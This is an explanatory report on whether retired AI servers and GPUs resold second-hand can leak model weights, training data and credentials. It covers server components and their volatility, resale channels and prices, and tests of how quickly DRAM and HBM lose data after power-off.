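# Data leakage from retired AI accelerators and servers sold second-hand

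## What an AI server holds and why a buyer might want it

Data leakage from retired hardware happens when a computer, or a part taken out of one, passes to a new owner with readable information still on it. This has long been a problem with office computers, and it now extends to servers built around accelerators, the chips that carry out AI computation, of which NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. AI companies and cloud providers replace these servers every few years, and many of the old ones go to other users, whole or in parts. A server that has trained or run a commercial AI model has handled the model itself, the data used to train it, customers' conversations, and the passwords and cryptographic keys to the owner's other systems, none of which the owner would want a stranger to have. There is no publicly known case of anyone recovering a model from a resold AI server.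 Whether this could happen depends first on what each part of the machine can retain without power.

### The parts of one server

The DGX B200 is a useful example because NVIDIA publishes its parts list and other eight-GPU servers have much the same layout. Its eight accelerators do the arithmetic, and each has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, list training data and the numbers that make up the model among the contents of this memory. When a language model is answering users, HBM also holds a cache, a running record of the text the model is processing.

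Two ordinary processors run the operating system and feed the accelerators data from host memory, which consists of 32 removable modules. Operators sometimes let the conversation caches overflow from HBM into host memory. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a recipe for running a large Chinese model on that serving software, gives three ways to do this.

The server also has ten solid-state drives. Two carry the operating system and mirror each other, so each has a full set of files. The other eight are NVMe drives, which attach directly to the server for speed. Together they form one large volume that NVIDIA labels a data cache.

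The remaining parts are small and easy to overlook. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate computer on the server board that lets staff restart, monitor and update the machine remotely. It stays available even when the B200 has too little power to start. The trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that stores keys. Firmware chips hold the code that runs before the operating system loads. The network cards have their own firmware, and two of the B200's cards are BlueField-3 units, which also have their own processors.

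For resale, the important distinction is between volatile parts, which need power to keep their contents, and non-volatile parts, which don't. Server makers publish documents listing which parts are which. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a 2021 GPU server, covers the small components that NVIDIA's parts list leaves out. In the table, the memory and drive sizes are for the DGX B200, and the other sizes are for Dell's server.

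| Part | Size | Without power | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | 1,440 GB | Loses data | Model, training data in use, conversations in progress |
| Host memory | 2 TB | Loses data | The same material in transit, keys in use |
| Operating-system drives | 2 × 1.92 TB | Keep data | Logs, settings, passwords, access keys |
| NVMe data drives | 8 × 3.84 TB | Keep data | Datasets, copies of models |
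| BMC storage | 8 GB | Keeps data | Management software and settings |
| TPM | 128 bytes | Keeps data | Encryption keys |
| Main firmware chip | 32 MB | Keeps data | Start-up code |
| Built-in network port | 8 MB | Keeps data | Firmware |

Dell lists nearly forty non-volatile items, including the controllers in the power supplies. Most hold only firmware or part numbers, and Dell states that neither user programs nor the operating system can write to most of them in normal operation. However, the card that manages the disks has 8 GB of backup flash that no user program can write to, but which receives cached disk data, potentially including user data, when the power fails.

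Network cards need the same check. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Letter of Vloatility* [sic], the company supplies letters of volatility on request, and they cover whether a card retains any user data. Some parts have also become easier to remove. In the DGX B300, NVIDIA put the BMC on a replaceable module, which an owner could in principle take out before a sale.

### Weights, checkpoints, training data and keys

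Model weights are the numbers an AI model has learned. Someone with a full copy of them, and the code to run it, can use the model. The size of a copy is roughly the number of weights times the bytes each one takes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model in the vLLM recipe, has 1.6 trillion weights and stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, which gives an estimate of about 800 GB. Some weights are stored at higher precision, so the files total about 865 GB, or 893 GB with an add-on that speeds up answers. A single B200 data drive could hold four copies.

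A thief with a complete set could run the model without paying or being watched, retrain it to drop its refusals, or pass it on. RAND (2024) counted only two further requirements, computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. Neither is much of an obstacle here. Model files usually travel with a configuration file that describes the architecture, and a person who has bought a working eight-GPU server has bought the computing power along with it. The owner has no way to cancel a stolen copy. (DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so a leftover copy of that model is worth nothing to a thief. It serves here as a stand-in for closed models, whose makers do not generally publish such details.)

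A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training. It normally includes the state needed to resume training, such as the optimizer's record of recent adjustments, so it is larger than the weights alone. NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture* says the files can reach terabytes. Engineers save checkpoints because hardware in large clusters fails often, daily and sometimes hourly according to Guo and Tomlinson. A late checkpoint is as useful to a thief as the finished weights, and it also allows training to continue from that point. An early one may predate the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

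A thief can exploit training data without special hardware, just by reading it. Much of it is text from the public web, which has little value because anyone can collect it. Hospital records, or internal documents that a company gathered to adapt a model to its business, can be worth far more, and leaking them may harm people who never owned the server.

Credentials are the smallest of these secrets. They include the keys that encrypt drives, the logins that one machine uses to access another, and the tokens that give access to cloud accounts. A thief can use a working credential to enter systems that are still running, which may hold far more than the retired server ever did. Unlike weights, credentials can lose their value quickly, because the old ones stop working once the owner changes them, but the owner has to know which ones were on the machine.

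### When one server has the whole model

A large model is usually too big to train on one server, so engineers divide it into pieces called shards. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the main methods. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer, and pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different machines. Some models are made of many parallel blocks, called experts, of which only a few work on any one piece of text. Expert parallelism spreads these blocks across machines. Data parallelism adds groups of machines that train copies of the same model on different data.

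A buyer who ends up with one training server should expect only a fragment of a model, which might reveal something about the model's design but would not run. *Piper* (2026) reports training a 1.7-trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers. If the parameters divided evenly, each server would have held about 13 billion of them, less than one percent of the model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes spreading the layers of a 220-billion-parameter model over eight servers and the experts over the processors inside each server. The run used 256 servers, enough for 32 such groups. Rebuilding that model from the servers' memory would have required eight machines, one for each stretch of layers. Both runs were engineering tests, and commercial labs publish less about how they divide their work.

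A single server that answers users can hold a complete model. The vLLM recipe runs all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one server with eight H200 or B300 accelerators, and Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, tells customers to load it on one eight-GPU B200 machine. Whether the model fits depends on the server's GPU memory. According to NVIDIA, the DGX H200 has 1,128 GB, which is enough, while the older DGX H100 has 640 GB, so the same files would need at least two. Whether the strongest closed models also fit on one server is a guess, because their sizes are not public.

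A server may store a complete model on disk even when each of its accelerators loads only part of it. In the vLLM recipe's example with several machines, every worker must find the complete checkpoint at its model path. If that path leads to a local drive, as Lambda's instructions suggest with a cache folder on the rented machine, each server sharing the model has a full copy. A server that answered users therefore looks like a better prospect for a second-hand buyer than one used only for training.

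The eight data drives work as a RAID 0 array, which splits files into chunks and spreads them across all the drives, as NVIDIA's *Storage* guide for older DGX machines explains. The chunks in the guide's example are 512 kilobytes. A single drive removed from such an array would hold only parts of a model file hundreds of gigabytes in size, but it could easily contain a complete password file or short document, because these are smaller than a chunk.

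### Three kinds of buyer

Nobody seems to have published a study of who searches used AI hardware for data. Guo and Tomlinson name malicious attackers, industrial espionage and state-sponsored actors as threats to AI data centers, but they do not list disposal or resale among the threats. For this report, it is enough to group the people who might search the hardware roughly by how much effort they would make.

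Some buyers, such as refurbishers, university labs or hobbyists, find data by accident when they plug in a drive and see somebody else's files. They read only what an ordinary computer displays, so encryption or competent erasure stops them completely. They may well report the find, but they may also post it online, which exposes the data to others even if they mean no harm.

A criminal who buys drives to search them wants the most valuable data for the least effort. The easiest way to get it is to scan many drives automatically for passwords, payment details and personal records, which are small, easy to recognize and easy to sell. Model weights are a less obvious target because they are hard to sell quietly, although an AI company might pay to keep them off the internet.

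A state intelligence service can instead choose a victim first and then look for that victim's old equipment. It can wait years, and it can afford to buy a whole batch to get one machine and to pay specialists to examine parts that other buyers would throw away. It could also try to collect several shards of one model. A company spying on a competitor would work similarly, but with less money. Both would have difficulty finding out who originally owned a given lot, and resale through several brokers makes that harder.

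### What has to go wrong

Data leaks from a piece of hardware only if the data was written to it, the data survived erasure, the hardware was sold, and the buyer could read and use the data.

Data is often written to an AI server's drives without anyone deciding to save it there. On its *Configuring Storage* page for the DGX A100, NVIDIA tells owners to keep long-term data on separate shared storage and to use the internal drives as a cache, which still holds copies of the data. According to NVIDIA's *Storage* page for the newer DGX GB200, that system can be set up to copy a dataset to its local drives automatically the first time a job reads it, so an engineer may fill the drives without ever saving anything to the server.

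Whether data survives on a retired server depends on how the owner erased it. NVIDIA's *Security* page for the DGX H100 and H200 describes secure deletion as more secure than deleting files or reformatting. If the owner destroys a drive instead of selling it, no buyer can recover its data.

Whether a buyer can read the data can depend on whether the server was sold whole. The B200's data drives can encrypt themselves, and NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives* describes how an owner can make them lock whenever they lose power. The owner has to turn locking on, and the tool for doing so does not cover the operating-system drives. Once locking is on, a data drive sold separately stays locked. But the complete server stores the keys in its TPM or file system and unlocks the drives automatically when it restarts, so someone who buys the whole machine may get the keys along with the drives.

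The chance of a leak from one drive is the product of four probabilities, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps have happened:

P(leak) = P(written) × P(survives erasure) × P(sold) × P(read and used)

Suppose, for illustration, that each is one in ten. The product is then one in 10,000 per drive. A thousand servers like the B200 contain 10,000 drives, so an owner retiring that many servers should expect about one leak. One missed drive is enough to expose a password, but recovering a model spread across a RAID 0 array requires all eight data drives from the same server to escape erasure and reach the same buyer. This is more likely than it sounds, because a server that skips the erasure step altogether is sold with data on all eight.

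## When AI servers are retired and how they are sold

The reason for retiring a server can affect how well its owner erases it before passing it to someone else. A planned replacement leaves time for erasure, but an expiring lease sets a deadline, and a broken machine may not start.

### Why owners retire servers

An AI server may still work when its owner replaces it. Owners usually replace servers because a data center has a fixed supply of power and newer chips do more computation per watt. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, describes the choice in *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 note from Princeton CITP. The operator can keep running old chips or use the same power for new ones that earn several times as much per kilowatt. Kshirsagar adds that once power and cooling cost more than a chip earns, the chip is not worth running, however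 cheap it is to buy.

In late 2026, the H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2022, still rented for far more than it cost to run. The price in November was about $3.11 an hour. If the chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, power costs 13 cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, buildings and networking cost more than the power, but the margin is still wide. An owner with spare power therefore has little reason to switch an H100 off, but an owner already using its full supply loses the income a newer machine would earn in its place. Even then, replacing the H100 can be difficult. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems need full liquid cooling, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, a 2026 market guide from Luxor Technology, a firm in the trade. A hall built for air-cooled servers would need rebuilding first.

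When one GPU in a server fails, the owner will normally replace it and keep the rest of the server. Philpot cites Meta's figures for a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, which was interrupted by 148 GPU failures. At that rate, about 6 percent of the GPUs would fail in a year, though Philpot estimates 9 percent.

The end of a data center lease is becoming a more common reason to retire servers. US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but a credit-rating report, *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), describes shorter, renewable leases for AI that match the useful life of the computing equipment. A tenant who leaves at the end of such a lease has to move or sell all of its aging machines there at once. The end of a customer's rental contract is a less important reason for retirement. Philpot reports that when contracts for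 some of CoreWeave's H100s expired, the company rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. Liquidation and repossession also put machines on the market, at times the original operator does not control.

### Depreciation periods

Large cloud providers do not publish retirement schedules for their servers, so people often estimate them from depreciation periods. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years a company expects to use it. A $300,000 server with no expected resale value costs $50,000 a year over six years, or $60,000 a year over five.

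| Company | Depreciation period for servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Some cut from 6 in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Lengthened in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Upper figure raised from 4 in July 2022 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | – |
| Lambda | 5 years | – |
| Nebius | 4 years | – |

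The cloud companies' periods come from their filings. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) quotes Alphabet's period. Hudson Labs, which extracts data from filings, gives Microsoft's range for fiscal 2026 and Meta's period. Philpot gives the figures for the last three companies, which rent out GPUs.

These periods are estimates, and companies revise them. Amazon lengthened its period from five years to six in January 2024, then returned to five for some equipment a year later. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the shorter period to the pace of AI development and put the extra depreciation that year at $1.4 billion. Meta lengthened its period in January 2025, which reduced its depreciation that year by $2.92 billion. The two companies may have different plans for their equipment. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that accounting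 rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, not as a physical property of the hardware. A company that plans to sell after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates. Because the periods cover broad classes of servers and networking equipment, they tell us little about GPU servers.

Actual retirement can come earlier. Cooper notes that Amazon took about $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early. IntuitionLabs points out, however, that the filing does not show whether this equipment included GPUs or whether any of it was resold.

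Retirement can also come later. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, said that AWS had never retired an A100, NVIDIA's 2020 chip, except when one failed. He explained that some scientific customers need more numerical precision than the newest chips offer, according to Fintool, a financial research service. Microsoft's Azure cloud withdrew its V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after that chip's launch. Philpot treats this period as the service life, but Azure may have installed many of the chips well after launch. Google was still running seven- to eight-year-old chips of its own design at full utilization in late 2025, according to a research note reported in *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025).

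Some investors think companies depreciate servers over much too long a period. Michael Burry estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, who counts hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. This is a reasonable test of whether the purchase was a good investment, but a poor guide to when the server will be unplugged. Once an owner has paid for a server, running it is profitable for as long as it earns more than it costs to run, unless the owner needs the power for better hardware.

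### From the rack to the next owner

A retired server usually passes through at least one intermediary. The owner hands it to an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm, a company that collects, erases, resells or scraps used equipment. The ITAD firm tests the machine and decides whether to sell it whole, take it apart or scrap it. A refurbisher may then replace worn components and add a warranty, while a parts dealer buys only the components it can sell. Brokers arrange sales between these companies and may never handle the hardware. Some firms do several of these jobs. Philpot names Procurri and Bitpro as ITAD firms in the GPU trade, and Alta Technologies as a reseller that inspects and guarantees used NVIDIA systems.

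The next owner is often a GPU rental firm that wants capacity for less than new machines cost. Smaller companies and research institutions also buy used hardware, as do buyers in regions where new GPUs are hard to get. Resellers such as Alta and ServerMonkey limit their warranty to the first buyer, so it doesn't carry over if the machine is sold again.

It is less clear who the sellers are. Philpot writes that the large clouds dominate supply as they replace older fleets. That seems to conflict with Garman's remark, at least for A100s at the largest cloud. More of the used A100s may come from the other sellers Philpot lists, such as companies closing AI projects and Bitcoin miners leaving the GPU business. If so, much of the hardware on sale comes from organizations that rarely retire servers and have had less practice erasing them.

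There seems to be no public account of the step at which drives are removed from the machine. The owner can remove them before the server leaves, which is safest because no outsider has handled them yet. Otherwise the ITAD firm can remove them on arrival, or a refurbisher can do so while preparing the server for sale, and until then the data stays in the machine. If nobody removes them, they reach the buyer. Philpot mentions that used GPU servers often need new memory and storage, which could be because the drives were removed or because they were worn out. He also reports that prices for server drives rose sharply from late 2025, which gives whoever removes a working drive more reason to sell it instead of shredding it.

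### Complete systems and parts

A used server with eight H100s sold for roughly $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, by Philpot's figures, against about $500,000 for a new server with NVIDIA's B300 chips. The used price comes to $18,750 to $22,500 per GPU, including its share of the server's other parts. The marketplace Compute Exchange put a single used H100 of the type in such servers at $22,000 to $27,000 for the third quarter of 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. At these prices, a seller would earn more by taking the server apart, but the figures come from different months and dealers, and dismantling takes labor.

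An accelerator's physical format also affects its resale price. Some accelerators are expansion cards that fit many servers. Others, including those in most eight-GPU machines, are modules that work only on a special board. IntuitionLabs quotes a forum user who had seen A100 modules for as little as $2,500 because most people couldn't use them, while refurbished A100 cards cost about $7,800. Sellers can avoid this problem by keeping the modules on their board. Philpot found a used board with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or roughly $1,800 per chip.

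Someone who buys a whole server may get both its data drives and their encryption keys. A buyer who takes only a board of GPUs gets none of the drives, which may have gone to a dealer in used storage. Whoever buys one of those drives is unlikely to know that it came from an AI server.

### What the prices and volumes can show

Quotes for a used A100 in 2026 ran from $2,000 to $18,900. Memory size and condition explain part of the spread, but sellers' interests also play a role. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) describes a glut, with A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 and owners replacing clusters in under three years. The company is a dealer, and dealers who buy from owners gain if those owners expect prices to fall. Compute Exchange quoted $7,000 to $9,500 for the 80 GB version, and the trading venue behind Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* showed $9,490.

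Nearly all of these are asking prices or dealers' estimates. They roughly indicate what sellers hope to get, and a series from one dealer for one product may suggest whether prices are rising or falling, but they don't establish what buyers paid or how many machines were sold. The rental market gives some idea of how far advertised prices can differ from actual ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour, 29 percent above an index of actual transactions.

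Reports of collapsing prices and reports of strong demand mostly describe different periods. Used H100s reached $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024, then fell steeply as supply recovered. Rents also fell, from a peak of over $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025, according to Kshirsagar. But by November 2026 the H100 rent had risen almost 60 percent in a year, to the $3.11 mentioned above, according to the newspaper 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily)'s *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). CoreWeave's prices for its A100 and H100 generations rose 30 to 50 percent in a single quarter. The recovery was uneven. In May, rents for the H200, a later version of the H100, dropped about 40 percent in three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*.

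Rents can rise without resale prices rising too. The newspaper also cited the financial site ZeroHedge's explanation that lenders had begun to offer smaller loans against chips, so companies that would have bought hardware had to rent it. In that case, tighter lending would raise rents and weaken demand for used machines. There is also some evidence that hardware prices were firm. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026) reported in September that B200 accelerators were selling for more than at their launch a year earlier.

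Volumes are even harder to establish than prices. When Compute Exchange opened its market for used GPUs in July 2026, it said requests had ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). These requests may not have led to sales. Compute Exchange's chief executive also founded Silicon Data, which produces the H100 rent index that both Kshirsagar and the newspaper use, so two of the main sources on this market are not fully independent of each other. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but this is again a dealer's estimate.

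### Whether buyers can absorb the retired chips

In response to critics of long depreciation periods, such as Kshirsagar, an NVIDIA spokesperson said that a secondary market redeploys older chips for inference (running finished models), scientific computing and other jobs, according to the Princeton CITP note. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* quotes NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, who argued in November 2025 that software updates keep extending the chips' lives and that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. Her remarks are better evidence of long use than of resale, since chips still in use by their first owner have not yet reached the second-hand market.

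Kshirsagar accepts that old chips will find buyers, but doubts that the buyers will pay enough to justify five- or six-year lives. He argues that this would require three conditions. First, there must be enough buyers, which he doubts because NVIDIA was selling more than $115 billion of data center equipment a year, while most businesses rent computing instead of running their own. Second, new supply must arrive slowly enough for the market to absorb each wave of old chips, but NVIDIA releases a better generation every 12 to 18 months. Third, rents for old chips must be healthy, but in December 2025 they barely covered running costs. He adds that a used H100 is useful only to someone with power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies as the likely sellers.

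Evidence on rents has since gone against Philpot, but his argument about supply is stronger because NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter in November 2026, nearly as much as the annual figure in his note. He expects hardware on today's scale to reach the second-hand market between 2028 and 2030. Until then, high rents give owners a reason to keep old servers running.

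China has already had something like the glut that Kshirsagar describes. According to TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, which relies on DigiTimes Asia's reporting, some AI data centers there were pulling these cards from their racks, refurbishing them and selling them for about $2,735 to $5,470 each. The RTX 4090D is a gaming card that NVIDIA adapted for China because of US export limits. Operators needed to keep at least 70 percent of capacity busy to break even, and many were below 20 percent, so selling the cards brought in money faster than renting them out. Some sellers may instead have been making room for equipment better suited to inference. The reporting doesn't cover what happened to the drives in the servers the cards came from.

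Conditions in China later reversed. James (2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers there had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling (*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*).

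## Whether accelerator and host memory keep data after power-off

A GPU board sold on its own has no drives, so the memory packaged with the accelerators is the only part big enough to hold a model. Like the server's host memory, it is volatile, meaning it loses its data without power. The data can take seconds, or occasionally minutes, to fade, so Dell's description of the loss as immediate is slightly simplified. Nothing readable should remain in either kind of memory by the time a courier delivers an unplugged server. The main exception is a type of memory module designed to keep data after power-off.

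### How memory loses data

Accelerator memory and host memory are both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the chip. A full capacitor stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others, and an empty one stands for the opposite value. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller must regularly restore it, a process called refreshing. In HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, the controller sends a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds on average and refreshes every cell within about 32 milliseconds (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023, *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*).

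The refresh schedule has to suit the weakest cells, but most cells can hold data much longer without a refresh. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that retention times range from milliseconds to many hours. When a chip loses power, the weakest cells therefore fail first, and errors build up until the old data is indistinguishable from noise.

Heat speeds up the leak. Retention time falls exponentially as temperature rises, according to *Architectural Techniques for Improving NAND Flash Memory Reliability* (2018). When Yüksel and colleagues warmed one manufacturer's chips from 85 to 95 °C, the number of bits lost without refreshing rose 3.7 times. Cooling a chip slows the leak, and attackers have used this.

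### Tests on ordinary memory

Computer memory keeps its contents for several seconds at room temperature after losing power, even when someone pulls it out of the motherboard. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues showed this in *Lest We Remember* (2008), contrary to the earlier assumption that memory went blank immediately. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) reports that a chip they cooled to −50 °C with a can of compressed air retained 99.9 percent of its data for minutes. This makes possible the cold boot attack, in which someone takes the memory from a computer that is running or has only just shut down and reads encryption keys from it. Because the attacker must reach the computer before or just after it loses power, the attack is a serious threat to the owner of a stolen laptop, but much less of one to a company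 whose old servers spend days in a warehouse.

The firmware company 3mdeb has since tested newer memory. Its *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024) describes the method. A small program fills the memory with a known pattern, the tester cuts the power and restores it after a set time, and the program counts the changed bits. If 50 percent of the bits have changed, the data is completely lost, because random bits match the original half the time. *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) extends the tests to six DDR4 modules and six DDR5 modules, the current generation of ordinary computer memory, in two laptops and two desktops at about 18 or 19 °C.

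Most of the modules had lost nearly all useful data after about three seconds, and several were unreadable as soon as the power came back. One DDR4 module, a 4 GB Kingston, took two minutes. An 8 GB module from the same product line lost its data almost at once, and 3mdeb, which ran each series only once, could not explain the difference.

The table shows the first series for the slow Kingston module, with a calculation of how the errors would affect a model stored at four bits per weight. A weight is intact only if all four of its bits are unchanged, so if a fraction e of the bits has changed, the share of intact weights is (1 − e)⁴, assuming that bit errors are independent.

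| Time without power | Changed bits | Intact four-bit weights (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 seconds | 0.08% | 99.7% |
| 10 seconds | 6.3% | 77% |
| 20 seconds | 13.6% | 56% |
| 30 seconds | 23.4% | 34% |
| 60 seconds | 46.2% | 8% |
| 120 seconds | 49.5% | 6.5% |

Random guessing would get 6.25 percent of the weights right, so after two minutes essentially nothing of the model is left. Even after ten seconds, almost a quarter of the weights are wrong, and a thief would have no direct way to tell which ones.

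These tests have two weaknesses as evidence about servers. First, 3mdeb could not measure error-correcting memory, which servers normally use. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* explains that the start-up firmware has to overwrite such memory before using it, because reading uninitialized cells would trigger errors and halt the machine. Error-correcting modules use the same kind of chips as ordinary ones, with one extra chip for every eight, so there is no obvious reason for them to hold data longer.

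Second, a reading of 50 percent shows that the program could not recover the old data, but the charge may still have been there. Some memory controllers scramble data with a value that can change at start-up, which would produce the same reading. The gradual decline of the Kingston module is therefore better evidence of real decay than the instant failures of other modules.

Neither weakness matters much for resale, because one day in transit is 720 times as long as the two minutes the slowest module needed. The machine does have to be off, because a notebook in sleep mode keeps refreshing its memory, according to 3mdeb. Shutting it down stops the refresh, even with the battery still in place.

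### High-bandwidth memory

No one appears to have published a test of how long HBM keeps data after losing power. The closest is a small experiment by Yüksel and colleagues, who left HBM2 chips idle without refreshing them for one, two and four seconds. Some bits had changed within the first second. The idle chips served as a comparison for the study's main subject, a different fault in which heavy use of one row of cells corrupts others. Olgun and colleagues deliberately kept their HBM2 tests within the 32-millisecond refresh period, so their results don't show how quickly data decays.

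The idle chips had power throughout, so the HBM2 result cannot be converted into a time for an unplugged card. In a DDR4 module that Yüksel and colleagues left unrefreshed for 16 seconds, only about 400 bits per row had changed, out of several thousand or more. Most of 3mdeb's modules were unreadable much sooner, although they were far cooler. Cutting the power or restarting the machine may corrupt more data than a lack of refreshing alone.

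That HBM loses its data after power-off is therefore inferred from its design. Yüksel and colleagues state that DDR4 and HBM2 have the same cell array. For data to survive even a one-day delivery, HBM would have to hold it hundreds of times longer than the module that retained data longest in 3mdeb's tests. A few unusually good cells might keep their charge for hours, but those scattered bits would not be enough to recover a model.

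A buyer would also struggle to read any data left in an accelerator's memory. Host memory modules can be moved to another machine, but manufacturers solder GPU memory in place, according to the website for GPUHammer, an attack that corrupts bits in this memory. HBM is in the same package as the processor, so the buyer would normally have to start the accelerator and read the memory through it. Data center accelerators also use error correction, so their start-up may overwrite the memory, as a server's does. A laboratory with a spare card could settle most of this by repeating 3mdeb's test on it.

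### What LeftoverLocals showed

The buyer of a used GPU server might well find an AI model on its drives, but a security flaw called LeftoverLocals is no evidence that one could come from the GPU. *Enterprise GPU Sanitization* (2026) nevertheless warns that anyone who buys such a server "could steal your AI models" and cites the flaw as the reason. The unsigned article, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted on its news page, promotes Big Data Supply, a company that deals in used servers.

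Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report from a security firm, describes a flaw that could let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory. Local memory is a small scratch space inside each of the GPU's computing units, separate from the much larger global memory, which on an AI accelerator is the HBM. In the paper version of the report, also titled *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) state that the card they attacked, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 computing units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, or roughly 5.5 MB in total.

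The demonstration used a public language model with 7 billion weights. The attacker could read up to 5.5 MB from each of the model's roughly 33 layers, for the total of 181 MB per query quoted in the MEXC article. Only about 80 MB of this was weights, and most of the rest was data passing through the model. At five bits per weight, the whole model is more than 4 GB, so the attacker got less than 2 percent of it.

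That was enough to identify the model, and the attacker could then download a copy from the internet. The final layer's weights came to about 128 MB, too much to read from local memory, but the input to that layer was only 4 KB. The attacker could combine this stolen input with the downloaded weights to reconstruct the model's answers to the victim. The attack works only if the attacker can get the model some other way. Trail of Bits suggests that a more inventive attacker might do greater harm, but its own demonstration did not steal a model.

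The attack also needs a shared GPU that is switched on. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker's program must be listening on the same machine while the victim's program runs. Someone who buys the card later cannot do this, and local memory, like HBM, needs power to keep its data. The flaw also does not affect most of the hardware in question. Trail of Bits found it on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm devices, and Google confirmed it on some Imagination devices, but NVIDIA confirmed that its products were not affected.

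Earlier studies of leftover GPU memory are more relevant to resale in one respect, because they examined global memory, which holds a model's weights. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) recovered data from programs that had already closed, including Google Chrome and Adobe Reader. They report that such attacks also work on cloud computing platforms. GPUs left this data in place because clearing it was slow. In *EraseMe*, Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani (2019) cite measurements of 20 to 80 seconds to clear a whole card.

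Fang and colleagues proposed erasing only the parts of memory that hold the most information. They tested this on an AMD card that had displayed text documents. After they erased the fifth of memory pages that held the most information, a score for how much text an attacker could reconstruct fell from 80 out of 100 to less than 10.

All these attacks read data from a card that is still running. They matter for GPU rental, where strangers may use the same card one after another. They could also matter in an unusual sale where the servers never lose power, such as when a lender takes over a working data hall. Shutting the machines down for a few minutes before the handover should remove that risk.

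### Memory modules that keep data

Some modules fit into ordinary memory slots but keep their contents without power. One type, the NVDIMM-N, combines DRAM with flash storage. When the power fails, a battery or large capacitor keeps the module running long enough to copy the DRAM's contents to the flash, and the module copies them back when the server restarts. The backup flash on Dell's disk controller card works the same way.

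Intel's Optane persistent memory used a different kind of cell, which holds its value without power. Intel announced in 2022 that it was winding down the business, but used servers may still contain the modules. The largest held 512 GB, so two of them could hold all 865 GB of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A buyer may be able to read data left on an Optane module, depending on how the owner had set it up. The modules encrypt what they store. A module used as ordinary memory discards its encryption key each time the power goes off, which leaves the old data unreadable. If the module is used as storage, it keeps the key, so the owner has to set a passphrase to lock out the next user.

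Persistent memory modules seem to be uncommon in AI servers, and NVIDIA supplies the DGX B200 with ordinary memory. But a seller cannot rule them out from the server maker's list of non-volatile parts. Dell, for example, omits optional components that are not soldered to the motherboard from its list, so someone has to inspect the modules themselves. The seller should erase or remove any persistent ones, as with drives.

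### Traces of long-held values

Data held in memory can also leave a physical trace. A transistor kept at the same voltage for a long time wears and slows down slightly, an effect known as bias temperature instability. A part of a chip that has held a 1 for weeks therefore ages differently from one that has held a 0. Clearing the memory or switching off the power does not undo this, although the trace partly fades with time.

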